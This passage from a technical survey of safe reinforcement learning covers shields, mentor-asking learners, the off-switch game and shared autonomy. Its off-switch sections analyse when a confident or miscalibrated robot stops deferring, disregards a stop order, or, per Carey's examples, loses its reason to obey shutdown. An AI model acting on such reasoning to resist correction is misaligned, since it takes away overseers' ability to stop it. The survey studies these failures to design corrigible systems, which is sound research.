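where t is the time to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The learner tried catastrophic actions often at first, so examples were plentiful. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a learner would take 110 days without a break. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, a person might have to watch for at least a year. These estimates assume the slow-learning algorithms of 2017, but faster ones don't necessarily help, because a learner that quickly avoids catastrophes also supplies fewer examples.

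Saunders and colleagues suggest that learners could seek out catastrophes early on, while a human is there to block them.

### What the learner knows without its shield

Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of Snake to test what happens when the shield is removed. Each player steers a snake around a maze to collect apples, and can also win by making the other snake crash. The shield blocked moves that risked a collision.

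Four learners each trained for 270,000 steps, with rewards that encouraged risky attacks on the other snake. The first had no shield. The second had a strict shield, which blocked any move with a risk above 1 per cent. The third had the same shield but also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty as for losing a game. The fourth had the same penalties as the third but a permissive shield, which blocked only moves with a risk above 50 per cent. All three shielded learners earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Each final policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

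| Training | Wins without a shield | Average reward without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 39 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 60 | 919 |
| Permissive shield and penalties | 741 | 45 | 925 |

When all the learners played without a shield, the one that had also trained without one did best. The learner with the plain strict shield did badly because it never experienced the results of the blocked moves, so nothing in its data indicated that they were worse than safe moves.

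The penalties, which should have supplied that information, helped but didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a possible reason. An unshielded learner loses points when it crashes, whereas the shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash later. Because the penalised move is further from the danger, the safety rule may be harder to learn. The shielded learners' lack of practice at escaping from the positions that follow a bad move may also have contributed.

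With the shield on, the four policies won between 906 and 925 games, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Removing the shield gradually

Carr and colleagues compared sudden and gradual removal on six small grid tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a robot that is often out of sight. The learner trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. In the removal tests, the researchers kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations per task, counting at most one per episode.

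| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually lets the learner occasionally receive the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still blocks most unsafe actions. The figure of 27 is partly due to the protection that remained as the shield faded, so the counts after learning are better evidence that the learner had stopped relying on the shield.

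Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the learner had about half as many violations as one that had never had a shield, which is the opposite of the result in Snake. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Carr and colleagues' learner kept learning after it lost the shield, while the Snake policies were fixed before their tests. The grid tasks also give little reward until the learner reaches its goal, and a learner without a shield may rarely get that far. Starting with a shield gave the learner more successes to learn from. In one grid task, a random policy reached the exit about 1 per cent of the time without the shield and 8 per cent with it.

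Removing a shield gradually still requires some violations of its rules. Carr and colleagues recommend gradual removal when the shield is too cautious and breaking its rules is unfortunate but not critical. A few dozen crashes may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

### Faster and safer training

A shield can make learning much easier while it is on. Pranger and Könighofer compared learners with and without a shield in two gridworlds, averaging over five runs. In one, the learner had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The shielded learners earned high rewards early and seldom fell in, while the unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other, the learner had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded learner soon managed this, but the unshielded one never learned an effective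 way to avoid capture.

These 2026 results don't contradict the Snake tests, because they measure performance during training, with the shield still on. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* similarly reports no crashes with a shield, while in all but one environment, unshielded learners reached unsafe states even after training.

### When a permanent shield costs nothing

If the shield is permanent, the learner only needs to perform well with it on, and *Safety Filtering While Training* measures this performance. But the shield might still hold the learner back by blocking useful actions.

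*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *perfect* filter causes no such loss in the long run. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the learner can stay safe forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the learner in Ω. A perfect filter φ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. The learner trains in an induced environment with transition probabilities P(s′|s,φ(s,a)).

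The best return in the filtered environment equals the best return of any policy that never fails. A policy that never fails passes through the filter unchanged, so the learner can do at least as well as any such policy. The filter lets only safe actions through, so the learner can't do better. A learner that comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is therefore within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter stays on.

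The theorem also assumes that the learner starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the environment changes. It does not cover how fast the learner learns. A filter that is too strict can also permanently reduce the learner's reward. If the fastest safe route gives a reward of 10 and a slower one gives 6, a filter that blocks the fast route leaves the learner with 4 less, however long it trains.

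Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to drive to a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled area. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely afterward. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both filters led to final returns at least as good as those of the unfiltered methods.

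Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to games between two robots, where a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If both players train with perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither could do better by switching to another safe policy. The proof doesn't cover an opponent that may take unsafe actions. In a simulated game where four-legged robots race to each other's end of the field, their method won more often than eight other safe learning methods.

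Both theorems require the same filter during and after training. Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier studies found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, making the machine alternate between the policy's actions and the filter's. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise warns that a shield added after training can force the learner into safe but inferior behaviour. The Snake learner that trained without a shield showed no sign of this, and won 913 games after one was added.

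That learner also coped better when the shield was removed. Its wins fell from 913 to 870, while those of the learner trained with only the strict shield fell from 906 to 698. Relying on a permanent shield is therefore harmless only while the shield works.

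## Deciding when to hand over control

A shield can block only the dangers that its designers modelled or that a person pointed out to it. Designers can instead let the learner decide when to hand over control, so that it asks a mentor for help when it doesn't know what is safe. In HG-DAgger the human decides when to intervene, and in UniIntervene++ a trained scheduler does. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that relying on a mentor to step in is risky because the mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

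### A choice that nobody can undo

Suppose a learner has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The learner cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

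If the learner picks the first action with probability p, it ends up in the bad state with probability 1 − p when the first action is good and p when the second is. One of these probabilities must be at least one half, so over 1,000 steps the learner loses at least about 500 on average in at least one of the two environments. No algorithm can avoid this, because the only way to learn which action is good is to try one, and that can't be undone.

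The usual measure of such losses is *regret*, the expected reward of a reference policy minus the learner's. A learning algorithm succeeds if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. A *trap* is a state that makes sublinear regret impossible once the learner enters it.

Most guarantees of sublinear regret either rule out traps or don't count the loss from entering them. Some require that the learner can always return to any state, and others that someone resets it regularly. A third group measures regret only from the learner's current state. A learner in the bad state then has no regret, because no action there could earn more. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

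If a mentor knows the right action, the learner can solve the problem by asking once. The mentor takes the good action, and the learner earns a reward of 1 from then on. In larger problems, the learner must work out which situations justify asking and how far it can trust the answers.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's learner has one extra action, ⊥, which delegates the current step to an advisor. The advisor picks an ordinary action, and the learner observes that action and the next state. Kosoy treats the advisor as part of "the environment as perceived by the robot", an induced environment in which ⊥ is one of the available actions.

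The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that reduces the best reward achievable in the long run.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

Kosoy calls such an advisor *ε-sane*. If ε is 0.01, the advisor may choose a poor action 98 times in 100, as long as those actions do no permanent damage.

The learner starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It gives them equal probability and proceeds as follows:

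1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and adopts a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, it goes ahead. If even one hypothesis says that the advisor would never take the action, it delegates.
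3. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the first action leads to the good state and the advisor chooses it. Under the second, the two actions are swapped. Suppose the learner draws the first hypothesis. It would then take the first action, but the advisor would never take that action under the second hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The advisor takes the first action, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero, and the learner needs no further help.

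The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap. An action is safe if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis and the true hypothesis is among them. The learner discards the true hypothesis with probability at most η(N − 1).

The learner delegates only a limited number of times because it gains information from each delegation. The advisor takes the proposed action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the learner is following, but never takes it under another hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so observing the advisor provides, on average, information proportional to ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

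With suitable choices of η and T, and a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the regret satisfies

regret ≤ CΞ(1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + m)(τ + 1)]^(1/4)

Here regret is on a scale from 0 to 1, C is a constant, m is the number of actions and τ reflects how costly a mistake can be if it isn't fatal. The number of delegations, D, satisfies

P(D > K) ≤ C{Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K)[N⁶(ln N)³(1/ε + m)³/(1 − γ)]^(1/4)}

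The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner plans. If it plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on regret halves and the bound on the number of delegations doubles. Having ten times as many hypotheses raises the regret bound more than thirtyfold.

Regret here compares the learner with the best possible policy, so the learner can do much better than its advisor. Suppose there are ten buttons, all harmless, and only one gives a reward. An advisor who presses them at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, but a learner that always delegated to this advisor would get a tenth of the possible reward. Kosoy's learner uses the advisor to learn which buttons are safe and the rewards to learn which button gives them, so it gets nearly all of the possible reward if it plans far enough ahead.

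The first condition on the advisor must hold exactly. If the advisor has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking a fatal action, the check in step 2 can classify that action as safe, and the learner may choose it deliberately. The results also assume that the environment has finitely many states and that one of the learner's finitely many hypotheses is exactly right.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

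A learner can eventually ask for help in every state if there are finitely many, but a car's camera may never record exactly the same image twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners that must apply a mentor's answer to states that are similar, but not identical, to the one they asked about. The action at each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all T steps.

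Regret in this problem is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The learner never observes the probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

To transfer answers between states, the learner relies on *local generalisation*. Let μ(x,a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state x, and let π_m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two states x and x′,

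|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is how much difference it makes to use the mentor's answer for x′ when the agent is in state x. The right side is L times the distance between the two states. For example, if a doctor has said how to treat a patient with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a patient with a 3.1-millimetre spot.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor approaches zero, any algorithm's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof uses states between 0 and 1 and divides them into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use the answer in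 one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L equal to 1, the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. A wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together the wrong guesses reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would be so mild that the learner would have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving.

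Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, which for policies with two actions is the size of the largest set of states on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For example, one class contains the policies that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. None of them brakes at 20 metres but not at 10, so the class has a VC dimension of 1, even though it contains infinitely many policies. The class in the impossibility proof can produce every pattern of actions across all the sections, so its VC dimension grows with T.

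Plaut and colleagues' theorem requires a finite VC dimension and states that don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. Alternatively, the class can have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that allows any sequence of states. The algorithm then has two parts:

1. A standard learning method keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action. It asks the mentor at random steps and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answers.
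2. The algorithm finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is too far away, the algorithm asks again and follows the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The learner can still question the mentor in a state close to earlier ones if the mentor never chose the proposed action nearby. The first part limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the second limits the damage from each disagreement. If the states have n dimensions, total regret falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)).

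### Earning reward as well as surviving

A learner can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything, so the 2025 paper extends the method to Markov decision processes with rewards, traps and infinitely many states. It compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's on separate runs from the same starting point. Entering the bad state therefore counts against the learner even if it then does as well as anyone could there, because the mentor's run never entered that state.

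Plaut and colleagues split the regret into how much worse the learner's states are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. They treat a departure from the mentor's transition probabilities as the catastrophe to avoid. Any algorithm that keeps the total catastrophe regret, summed over steps, below R has a reward regret of at most (T + 1)R. Roughly, R limits the chance that the learner strays from the mentor's path, and a learner that strays can lose up to 1 in reward on each remaining step.

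Both the regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is sublinear for any n. The share of steps with a question therefore falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows what this rate implies if constants are ignored.

| Dimensions of the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
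| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The number of questions rises so fast with dimension because the learner has to cover the whole space with answers. Halving the distance between neighbouring answers takes about twice as many questions in one dimension but about a thousand times as many in ten. A 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent even though it assumes that the learner can recover from any error, so irreversible errors may not be the cause.

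A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so these bounds guarantee almost nothing for a car that learns from raw pixels. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting with recorded data so the learner doesn't have to ask about everything. The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

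### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter's learner, which needs no measure of distance, considers a countable set of *world-models* and updates their probabilities as it learns. The set can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The learner selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a number β, then chooses the plan whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

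Suppose three models have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Plan A is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0 in the third. Plan B is worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

| β | Models considered | Worst case for plan A | Worst case for plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | First | 0.9 | 0.5 | Prefers A |
| 0.85 | First and second | 0.1 | 0.4 | Prefers B |
| 0.95 | All three | 0 | 0 | Asks the mentor |

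The learner always lets the mentor act when its best worst-case value is 0. At each step, it also draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's from whatever situation it is in, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For an event E, this holds with a probability of at least

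1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. To understand c_E, imagine a model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The number c_E is this model's initial probability divided by w. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio never changes. If β is high enough, the learner keeps the gloomy model in its set, and any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The learner then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

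Nobody has to define E in advance, or even recognise it when it happens. If w is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 90 per cent, but a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the true model's probability would probably rise. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so the learner leaves anything new for the mentor to try first.

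Even a very pessimistic learner can do better than its mentor. Suppose choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them with equal probability. In the long run, the learner chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The three theories differ in what they need from the mentor and what they promise in return.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Cohen and Hutter |
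|---|---|---|---|
| The learner asks when | An action might be one the advisor would never take | The state is unfamiliar, and at random | The worst case is too poor, compared with the mentor |
| The mentor must | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | Follow a policy from a known, simple class | Follow a policy from a countable set |
| The learner does nearly as well as | The best policy | The mentor, from the same start | The mentor, from the learner's current situation |
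| Possible states | Finitely many | Infinitely many | Any history |
| Speed of learning | Bounded | Bounded, but very slow in many dimensions | No bound |

Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee measures performance from wherever the learner has ended up, so only the result about unprecedented events protects against traps. Their learner can also be computed only for very simple sets of models. Kosoy's theory and that of Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, so they don't cover a mentor who grows careless after answering the same question many times. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's behaviour depend on the whole history, but a careless mentor lowers the standard that their learner is guaranteed to reach.

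### When asking has a price

A learner that counts only its questions would treat ten short handovers as equal to one long one. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, instead charge for each change of control as well as for the time that each controller spends in charge. A separate program chooses the controller d_t at every step, and the total cost of a task is

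Σ_t [c(s_t,a_t) + c_control(d_t) + c_switch(d_t,d_{t−1})]

The first term is the cost of what happens in the environment. The other two are the cost of having d_t in control and the cost of switching from the previous controller.

For example, suppose a car reaches a difficult stretch of road with the machine in control. The machine's driving costs 2 per step and the human's costs 0.5. Human control costs a further 1 per step, and each switch costs 1. Over k steps, keeping the machine in control costs 2k, while handing over to the human and switching back at the end costs 1.5k + 2. The handover is worthwhile only if the stretch lasts more than four steps. If the human already has control, keeping it until the end and then switching costs 1.5k + 1, while switching to the machine at once costs 2k + 1, so the human should continue. The best choice therefore depends on who already has control,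 so the program's state must include that information.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues divide each step into two layers. In the first, the program chooses a controller and the controller picks an action. The current situation and that action form an intermediate state. In the second, the environment responds to the action. The program can therefore estimate each controller's habits separately from the environment's behavior.

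The program doesn't know either in advance, so it keeps a range of plausible values for each and plans as if the most favourable ones were true. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as much experience reduces the average loss per step to about a tenth. For a single team of controllers, its regret bound can be worse than that of UCRL2, a general-purpose method. With two controllers and eight possible actions, the bound is about twice as large, ignoring constants. The method has an advantage when several teams work in similar environments, because what the program learns about the road with one driver also applies to the next. In simulated driving around obstacles, it did better than general-purpose methods.

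Planning for the most favourable case, the opposite of Cohen and Hutter's approach, encourages the program to try controllers in situations where it has little experience of them, and a new episode begins whatever the result. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a road a single bad handover could cause a fatal crash. The analysis also assumes that switching doesn't change how anyone behaves, but a driver who has just taken the wheel may drive worse than one who has held it for a minute.

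### Asking once the robot is stuck

Some errors are irreversible for a robot but easy for a person to fix. A robot arm that knocks an object off a table can't continue until somebody puts the object back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents *PAINT*, a method that trains a robot to avoid states it can't recover from and to ask for a reset when it has probably entered one, so nobody has to watch it between requests.

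The robot needs examples of states it can and can't recover from. Once it gets stuck, it can't recover from any later state in that attempt, so labeling a whole recording only requires finding where it got stuck. PAINT does this by binary search. A person labels the middle state of the recording, and the search continues in the second half if the robot could still recover at that point, or in the first half if it couldn't. A recording of 50,000 steps needs about 16 labels instead of 50,000.

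A classifier learns from these labels, and the robot requests a reset when the estimated probability that it can still recover falls below one half. PAINT also gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a value of (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ), where R_min is the lowest possible reward, ε is a positive number that the designers choose, and γ is the discount factor. This is the total discounted reward the robot would get if it earned ε less than the lowest reward at every step forever. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value is −10.

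On difficult simulated tasks that involved moving objects, PAINT needed about 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But it learns what to avoid by getting stuck and asks for help only afterwards, so it is suitable for a robot that might drop things but not for one that could injure somebody.

### The off-switch game

The learners described so far benefit from a mentor's knowledge of what is safe or how to act well. A person may also know better than a robot whether the result of an action is desirable. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses this to explain when a robot has a reason to let a human switch it off.

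A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, while switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch.

Acting at once is worth E[U] on average. If the robot defers, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so the result is the larger of U and 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U,0)]. For every possible U, max(U,0) is at least U and at least 0, so the same must be true of the averages:

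E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

A robot with the same objective as the human therefore never loses by deferring to a rational human. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, but deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action when U is −10. If the robot already knew U, it would gain nothing by deferring.

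The robot in the off-switch game accepts an off switch because the human's decision gives it useful information, whereas safe interruptibility makes a learner ignore any information that interruptions might contain. The decision is informative because the human acts on something the robot can't observe, which is also why the icy-road data was misleading.

### When the human makes mistakes

The result changes if the human sometimes makes the wrong decision. Let p be the robot's probability that U is 10 rather than −10, and suppose the human decides wrongly with probability e in either case. Then

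value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Deferring is better than acting when the human's probability of being wrong, e, is less than the robot's, 1 − p, so the robot defers only in that case. The table shows the effect when the human is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
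|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

A robot that learns what people want will become more confident, so its reason to defer can disappear with training. Penalizing the robot for interrupting the human makes this happen sooner. If the penalty is 0.6 per question, the robot that is 90 per cent confident should also act without asking.

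*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from an imperfect human. It shows that a robot that infers the human's preferences from the orders can do better than one that always obeys. This advantage shrinks or reverses if the robot has the wrong model of what the human cares about or of how reliable the human is. The paper suggests that robots should look for signs of such errors and lean towards obedience.

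A robot with the wrong beliefs can also disregard an order to stop. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that a bad action is good, and a human who is wrong 5 per cent of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is good fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so the robot is still 84 per cent sure and would rather continue. A second, independent order would reduce this to 22 per cent. But if the robot had started out exactly 100 per cent sure, no number of orders would lower that probability.

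*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples where mistakes in the robot's reward function remove its reason to obey a shutdown command, which makes the designers' mistakes hardest to correct when correction matters most. Carey argues that obeying a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working properly, rather than on the designers specifying all of the robot's prior beliefs correctly.

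## Sharing control with a person who adapts

In the off-switch game, the quality of the human's judgement stays constant. But people who share control with a machine often change, sometimes because of how the machine behaves.

Suppose the car that cuts corners still earns 1 for rounding a corner properly and 2 for cutting it, and loses 10 in a crash. At first its driver prevents 95 per cent of the crashes, so cutting a corner earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average, and the car learns to do it. After the car has cut 100 corners, the driver trusts it, watches it less closely and prevents only 80 per cent of the crashes, so cutting a corner now earns 2 − 2 = 0 on average.

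If the car averages all its results, its estimate stays at 1 or above for another 50 corners, because the old results come from when the driver was attentive. By then it has crashed about ten times. If it kept only the last 20 results, it could react after about seven corners, but short records are unreliable. Even with an attentive driver, there is about an 8 per cent chance that 20 corners include three or more crashes, which would make cutting corners look worse than driving properly.

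The crashes may also make the driver attentive again. Cutting corners would then earn more reward, but a car that has stopped doing it collects no data showing this. The best policy keeps changing, partly in response to what the car does.

### How fast a partner can change

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, work out how quickly a partner can change before learning becomes impractical. The learner and its partner share one reward and repeat a task for T episodes. The learner knows how the environment works but sees the partner's policy for each episode only after that episode ends.

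To measure a change, add up how much the partner's action probabilities in a state differ from one episode to the next. The sum is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the partner switches to completely different actions. If this sum is never more than about T^(−α), for some α above 0, the learner's regret grows no faster than

T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4)

This is sublinear, with an exponent that depends on how much history the learner uses. If the learner uses the last Γ episodes and the partner changes by up to ρ per episode, the bound has two terms. One is proportional to TΓ^(−3/4) and comes from having too little data, and the other is proportional to ρTΓ and comes from using outdated data. They balance when Γ is ρ^(−4/7). The table shows the result for 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

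| α | Largest change per episode | Episodes of history to use | Average regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 193 | 0.02 |
| 1.75 | 0.0000001 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

The partner can still change a lot in total. When α is 0.5, the changes can add up to 100, which is enough for 50 complete reversals if each takes 200 episodes. However, the constants in the bound can be large because it grows with roughly the sixth power of the time it takes for the starting state's influence to fade.

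If α is 0, the partner can keep making changes of a fixed size however long the two work together. Radanovic and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would then solve a version of the *parity problem*. In that problem, a program must find which bits in a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this.

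The simplest way to forget old data is to restart learning at regular intervals, but this changes the learner's behaviour abruptly, and a person might react badly. Radanovic and colleagues therefore average the policies that the learner would choose from histories of every length up to Γ, so its behaviour changes gradually.

Regret here compares the learner with the best single policy against the partner's actual sequence of policies. It doesn't account for how the partner might have behaved with a different learner. A car could have zero regret with an inattentive driver even if its own driving had made the driver inattentive. Radanovic and colleagues add a *smoothness* condition to get a guarantee about the joint result. The condition limits how much damage a bad partner can do when the learner plays its half of the best joint policy. The pair then earns at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible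 return in the long run, where λ and μ describe the environment. If λ were 0.8 and μ were 0.2, this would be two thirds.

These theorems apply when the learner can see its partner's complete policy after every episode, whereas it can observe a driver's habits only in the situations that happen to arise.

### Using the person's input as an observation

In *shared autonomy*, a machine helps a person perform a task whose goal only the person knows, so the person still shares control after training. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, test this in Lunar Lander, where the pilot can see the landing site but the machine, or *copilot*, cannot. The copilot observes the craft's state and the pilot's latest command, and learns a Q-value for each action given both. The pilot is part of the copilot's induced environment, and the copilot can learn, without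 any model of goals, that a pilot who keeps steering left probably wants to land on the left.

A copilot that always took the action with the highest value would often ignore the pilot, who would then get no useful feedback from the controls. Reddy and colleagues' copilot instead executes the action closest to the pilot's command among those that are good enough. An action a is good enough if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (Q_max − Q_min)

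where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values in that situation. Suppose they are −10 and 0, and the pilot steers left with the main engine off, which has a value of −4. With a tolerance of 0.6, an action needs a value of at least −6, so the copilot obeys. With a tolerance of 0.3, it needs at least −3. If steering left with the engine on has a value of −2, the copilot does that, because it keeps the pilot's steering. With a tolerance of 0, only the best action is good enough.

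The researchers first used simulated pilots. The laggy pilot often repeated its last action, and the noisy one sometimes acted at random.

| Who flies | Successful landings | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 3% | 16% |
| Laggy pilot alone | 15% | 75% |
| Laggy pilot with copilot | 29% | 19% |
| Noisy pilot alone | 15% | 70% |
| Noisy pilot with copilot | 24% | 16% |

A third simulated pilot only steered towards the landing site and ignored gravity, and the copilot raised its success rate only from 0 to 6 per cent. In another test, a copilot trained with this pilot landed successfully in 46 per cent of episodes with it, while one trained with the laggy pilot never landed successfully with it. A copilot can therefore learn one partner's habits and be no help to another. But the copilot trained with the steering pilot helped the laggy pilot as much as the laggy pilot's own copilot did,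 and both pairs succeeded in 31 per cent of episodes.

Twelve people then played 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot. The order varied so that practice would not favour either condition. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot, and both average differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). People with the copilot also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. The researchers had strengthened the lander's legs because people found the standard game too hard.

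In a second study, four people flew a real drone. They had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Pilots rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot. They flew 20 episodes in each condition. The improvements in success and crash rates were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but Reddy and colleagues regard the evidence from four people as mainly anecdotal.

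The drone study used a tolerance of 1 when the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot had full control while giving a command and the copilot had full control the rest of the time. The study showed that people can divide a task with a machine by taking turns, but it did not test the rule for adjusting commands.

### Limiting how often the machine steps in

Reddy and colleagues' tolerance controls how bad a command has to be before the copilot changes it, but a user can't easily tell how often that will happen. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, limit the number of interventions directly, in three ways:

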